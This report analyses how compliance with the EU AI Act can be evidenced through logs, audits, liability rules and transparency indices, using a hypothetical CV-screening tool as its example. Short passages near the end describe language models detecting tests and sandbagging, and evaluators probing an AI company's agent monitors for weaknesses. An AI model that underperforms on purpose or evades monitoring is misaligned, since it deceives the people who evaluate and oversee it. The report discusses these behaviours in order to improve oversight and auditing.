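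*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, finds a similar weakness in records of how people work with AI. Ordinary logs cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors. The paper argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who decides, or from oversight that exists only on paper. It calls the missing information the "interaction-trace gap" and proposes that logs also record:

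- when authority passes between a person and the system;
- the system's declared role, and the role it has in practice;
- points at which a person exercises oversight;
- attempts to correct misunderstandings;
- signs that the person and the system had the same understanding of the task;
- who made the final decision.

The second item would be particularly useful for the screening tool. If recruiters follow its ranking in 259 of 260 cases, the tool is effectively making the decisions, even if the UK company describes the ranking as advice.

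The paper concludes that logs without such information are not enough to comply with Article 12 in high-risk work involving people and AI. That goes further than Article 12 itself, which prescribes no log fields for hiring tools. The argument is more convincing as advice on what a useful log should contain.

### What a recorded approval shows

In the sample log, recruiter R-08 confirmed the rejection of A-7714 at 11:32:50. Some researchers would count this as evidence of human oversight. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a person's logged decision to approve or reject an action as "precisely" the oversight the Act envisions. *Traccia* (2026), which presents a logging platform, likewise treats a recorded approval as implementing the Act's oversight requirement.

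Zhao and colleagues object that a confirmation only shows that someone using a particular account clicked a button. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits and remain aware of the tendency to trust its output too much, but a click isn't evidence that the person did either.

The surrounding entries can help, though they are better at disproving a review than at proving one. If R-08 confirmed 200 rejections between 11:20 and 11:40, each took six seconds on average, which is strong evidence that nobody read the CVs. If the log shows that R-08 had A-7714's CV open for three minutes before confirming, a proper review is plausible, but R-08 might have spent those three minutes on the phone.

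A written reason that mentions something specific in the CV would be better evidence. The employer could also add test applications that the tool has obviously misread and count how many of the errors recruiters correct. That would show how well the recruiters usually review rankings, though not whether R-08 reviewed this one.

A log may not show who used an AI system. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes one company's efforts to comply with the Act. The company's logging system recorded which customer organisation used the AI but not which person. Identifying individual users would have meant changing the login system and might have conflicted with data privacy.

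### What researchers have tested

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Second log outside the harness (Dai and colleagues) | Tests on five harnesses and 14 coding tasks |
| Hash chains with outside deposits (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Tests on artificial logs; speed also measured on five real agent runs |
| Checking and recording actions before they run (Nian and colleagues) | Median delay of 8.3 milliseconds; partial recovery of missing information in controlled experiments |
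| Recording agents on a user's computer (Zhang) | Tests of a prototype on one desktop computer |
| Rules for checking claims about agents (Zhao and colleagues) | Proofs and a constructed email case; method untested |
| Signed records linking an agent's work to its result (Kainan and Hershman) | Design only; no results from use |
| Labels and relationships for legal findings (Janssen) | Argument only; experiment planned |
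| Logging how people and AI work together (*Interaction-Trace Gap*) | Artificial hiring workflow and one public legal case, used as illustrations |
| Investigation methods by level of access (Dehghantanha and Homayoun) | Proposal and research agenda |

The best evidence is about alterations and omissions, and much of it comes from coding agents, whose actions a computer can check automatically. Little research has tested whether better logs would help a judge or regulator reach more accurate findings.

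### What a missing log costs in court

According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), people harmed by AI would need expert opinion, technical documentation, and system logs from the minutes before and after an accident to prove their claims under the liability rules then under discussion. Obtaining this evidence would be a considerable burden.

The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, reduces this burden. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. According to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must adopt it into national law by that date.

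A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, as Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains. But once the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. According to National Law Review, the grounds on which a court must presume a defect include failure to disclose evidence and breach of mandatory safety requirements.

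Suppose that an AI-controlled infusion pump, sold after the AI Act's logging rules apply to it, gives a patient an overdose. The consequences of a missing log would depend on why it is missing:

| Why the patient lacks the log | Likely result in a claim against the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer has it but ignores an order to disclose it | The court presumes that the pump was defective |
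| The manufacturer never built in the logging that the law required | The court can presume a defect, because the directive's recitals treat this as a breach of safety requirements |
| The manufacturer lawfully deleted it | No automatic presumption; the court can still presume a defect if proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely |
| The hospital has it and is not a defendant | The directive's disclosure duty does not reach it; the patient must rely on national procedural rules |

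The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, but that would be hard without a log. It therefore has a reason to keep logs longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. Under the directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the manufacturer's liability normally lasts ten years from the product's release.

The directive will not help applicant A-7714. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a lost job opportunity or discrimination on its own. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with disclosure rules that could have helped in such cases, but abandoned it in 2025.

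The applicant would have to rely on equality law, which can shift the burden of proof to the employer, as Britain's Equality Act does. In *Meister* (2012), a case from Germany, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else. However, a court could consider the employer's refusal to give any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination. An employer that has deleted its logs does not automatically lose, but if the burden shifts, it has to justify the 41 points without the record of what the tool failed to read.

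## Can documents and audits show that a provider complies?

A complete, unaltered log can show how the screening tool ranked applicant A-7714. To decide whether the UK company complied with the Act, the German authority also needs to know how the company tested the tool. It relies mostly on the company's own documents for this. A signed test report can support three claims, but it is weak evidence for two of them.

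| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The technical file contains a bias test report | The report | Nobody may have run the test |
| Engineers ran the test on version 4.2.1 before the sale | Raw results, dated test logs, interviews with the engineers | The test CVs may have been too easy |
| The tool treats equally qualified men and women alike | New tests by someone else, or records from real use | Other CVs or a later version may give different results |

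### From the legal text to a test

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) have tried to turn the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into checks that an assessor can carry out. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, they group the duties under 11 requirements, divide these into 48 smaller ones and attach 66 verification activities, drawing on ISO standards, an auditors' manual, the GDPR and research papers.

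Each activity is either a control, which examines procedures, documents or organisational safeguards, or a test, which measures how a system behaves. Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. The scheme also specifies whether each activity concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

| Requirement | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Robustness, accuracy and safety | 2 | 5 |
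| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Social and environmental effects | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 8 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 4 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |

The scheme therefore checks human oversight, accountability, quality management and record-keeping only by inspecting documents and procedures. That is hard to avoid for quality management, which consists largely of written procedures. An assessor could test human oversight, though, by giving recruiters misread applications, as described in the previous section.

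The scheme derives a test of calibration from Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the screening tool reports 90% confidence that an applicant has the required qualification. If an assessor checks 200 such cases and finds 180 correct, the tool is well calibrated. If only 140 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

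However, a well-calibrated tool can still be inaccurate. One that was right half the time and always reported 50% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but useless for hiring. The scheme covers performance more broadly under technical documentation, but there the assessor checks that the provider has compiled the evidence.

For bias, the scheme cites Articles 10 and 27. One test checks whether the provider examined its data for under-represented groups, and another checks whether it applied fairness metrics across protected groups. Under a literal reading, a company that calculated the metrics would pass the second test even if they revealed severe discrimination. Several robustness tests have the same weakness, since they check only whether someone has tested the system.

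Buscemi and colleagues applied the scheme to software that the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania is testing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. Their results describe what engineers did or should do, but give no error rates. They left out the metrics for protected groups, which have little relevance to network traffic. The case shows that engineers can apply the scheme to a real system, but not that the scheme can distinguish compliant systems from non-compliant ones.

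### Tests without a pass mark

Suppose 130 men and 130 women apply for a job, and the tool shortlists 39 of the men (30%) and 26 of the women (20%). The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of discrimination, but the AI Act sets no such threshold.

Even with an agreed ratio, one vacancy would provide little evidence that the tool treats men and women differently, because a gap this large would occur by chance more than one time in 20 if it treated them alike. If the same rates persisted over ten vacancies, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The men might still have been better qualified on average. Comparing only qualified applicants could then remove the gap, so the result depends on which metric the provider chose.

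Article 9(8) requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand. This should stop the UK company from choosing a threshold after seeing the results, if it can prove when it set the threshold. But the company can still choose a lenient one, and the authority would have to argue that it was not "appropriate".

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), model providers' safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. An outside evaluator can measure how often a model succeeds at a cyberattack, but there is no common success rate above which the provider must not release it.

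### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies make public. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, computation and use after release. The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

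The fall in the average score since 2024 overstates the decline in transparency. The project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the team made several indicators harder to meet. The team also added four companies with low scores, and without them the average would have been about 49. But some companies disclosed less than before, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

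Companies that had signed the Code of Practice scored slightly higher, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Open companies may be more willing to sign, so this does not show that the Code made them more open. A low score does not prove a breach of the Act, since most of the required documentation goes to authorities and customers.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation the Act requires. The average was 26.9 points out of 42, and scores ranged from 18 to 38. The ten highest-ranked models all have publicly available parameters.

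Safety frameworks score much worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best commitments of all 12 would score 54%. The criteria only resemble the Code's, and they measure what companies promise rather than what they do.

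Those promises also change, often without a clear announcement. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks. Where companies published an account of their revisions, it did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if vague mentions are accepted. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. An AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern.

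The Code requires signatories to send framework updates to the AI Office, but according to Zhu it does not require them to list every changed commitment. A list would take little effort to write and would save the office's small staff from comparing long documents line by line.

Outsiders can't assess the full Model Reports against the Code because providers submit them to the AI Office in confidence. For most measures in the Code's third draft, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in the public documents of at least five companies, but it does not treat these passages as evidence of legal compliance. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that companies' actual safety practices fell below the Code's standard.

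Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral has signed the whole Code, so either signing is weak evidence of a company's practice or the reviewers could not see documents that Mistral gave to the AI Office. The institute also campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and the grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement.

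### What an auditor learns from more access

An auditor who has only documents can find missing tests, contradictory dates and conclusions that do not follow from the results, but will usually miss results that the company left out. Querying the system as well may reveal faults missing from the technical file, such as the lost text in two-column CVs. The auditor still needs internal records and interviews with staff to learn whether the company followed its own procedures and what other models it runs.

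*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for developers of the most advanced models. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What an audit could reveal | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in documents | Intentional concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
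| 2 | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
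| 4 | Continuous; also hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In late 2025 most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of one product can give a misleading picture of the company. For example, a favourable report on OpenAI's public chatbot would have provided little information about the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face breach.

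*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two assessments in 2026 that went further by placing evaluators inside a company. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

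The Anthropic assessment is good evidence that outsiders can find faults a company has missed. The OpenAI investigation shows that working in a company's offices does not guarantee access to the evidence. Neither was designed to measure how much more the evaluators found than they would have from documents.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and to fully limit emissions only during the test. A language model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody programmed it to. It may, for instance, hide a dangerous ability by performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

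A test that finds a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than one that finds none. If a model breaks into a test network, it has the ability to do so, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the evaluators may not have brought it out. Brundage and colleagues include checks for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) from level 2 upwards, because evaluators need access to the model's internals to look for signs of it.

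The Code already provides for some of this access. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists activations among the things signatories should give outside evaluators. Activations, the numbers a model computes internally, may contain signs that it has detected a test. Evaluators can also compare test results with records from ordinary use. To test the screening tool, the authority could use altered copies of real CVs, with the applicants' permission, because invented ones may look artificial.

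### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Evaluators of advanced models depend on the developers for access and sometimes for money, and an evaluator who writes a critical report could lose the next contract. Biometric companies that need a notified body can likewise choose which one to use. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index said that AI companies' external reviewers were not truly independent.

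Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would pay. They also want a body that supervises the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects accounting firms in the United States. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain business from mandatory audits, though these safeguards would also restrict those organisations.

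Strict independence rules would shrink an already small pool of experts. METR took part in both assessments inside companies, and few other groups have comparable experience. Control over publication may therefore matter as much as payment. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would state whether the removals affected the conclusions.

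### Checking declared computation and test results

The November open letter to EU leaders called for checks on providers' claims. For computing power, an auditor could compare a declared training run with the company's hardware records. Suppose the UK company's supplier declares 3.6 × 10^25 operations for its new model. Its records show 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and it says that training used 40% of that capacity. The run should have taken:

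3.6 × 10^25 ÷ (20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 4.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 52 days

If the chips were busy for 104 days, the supplier may have trained a second model of the same size, or it may have done a single run that used only 20% of the capacity. To tell the difference, the auditor would need detailed logs from the chips. Brundage and colleagues envisage such accounting at level 3. At level 4, they add hardware attestation, in which the hardware provides verifiable evidence of what it ran.

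Test results are easier to check, because an auditor can repeat a sample of them. If a Model Report contained 40 evaluations and four had false results, an auditor who repeated ten at random would have about a 70% chance of catching at least one of the four. Repeating tests would not reveal an unfavourable evaluation that the company had left out of the report. Evaluators with access to internal records and staff would have a better chance of finding it.

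The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. These promises are voluntary, whereas Illinois requires large developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. The AI Act does not require such an annual audit of model providers, although the Commission can itself demand extensive access.

Companies object that evaluators working inside the company could learn trade secrets or uncover facts that lead to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising evaluators and limiting what they can take away. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers, so secrecy is a better argument against publishing everything than against letting an auditor see it. The fear of lawsuits is a poor reason to exempt a company from scrutiny, but it could lead companies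 to give evaluators less access when access is voluntary.

Assessments also take staff time. Standard contracts would reduce the work, but even a level 1 audit would be too expensive for many small firms. The proposals target developers of the most advanced models, and a hiring tool needs less extensive checks. If an authority ran 300 pairs of CVs through the screening tool, each pair differing only in layout, and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that the error rate for similar CVs was below 1%. It could use the same confidential set on every competing tool and replace the CVs regularly, so that companies could not tune their products to the test set.
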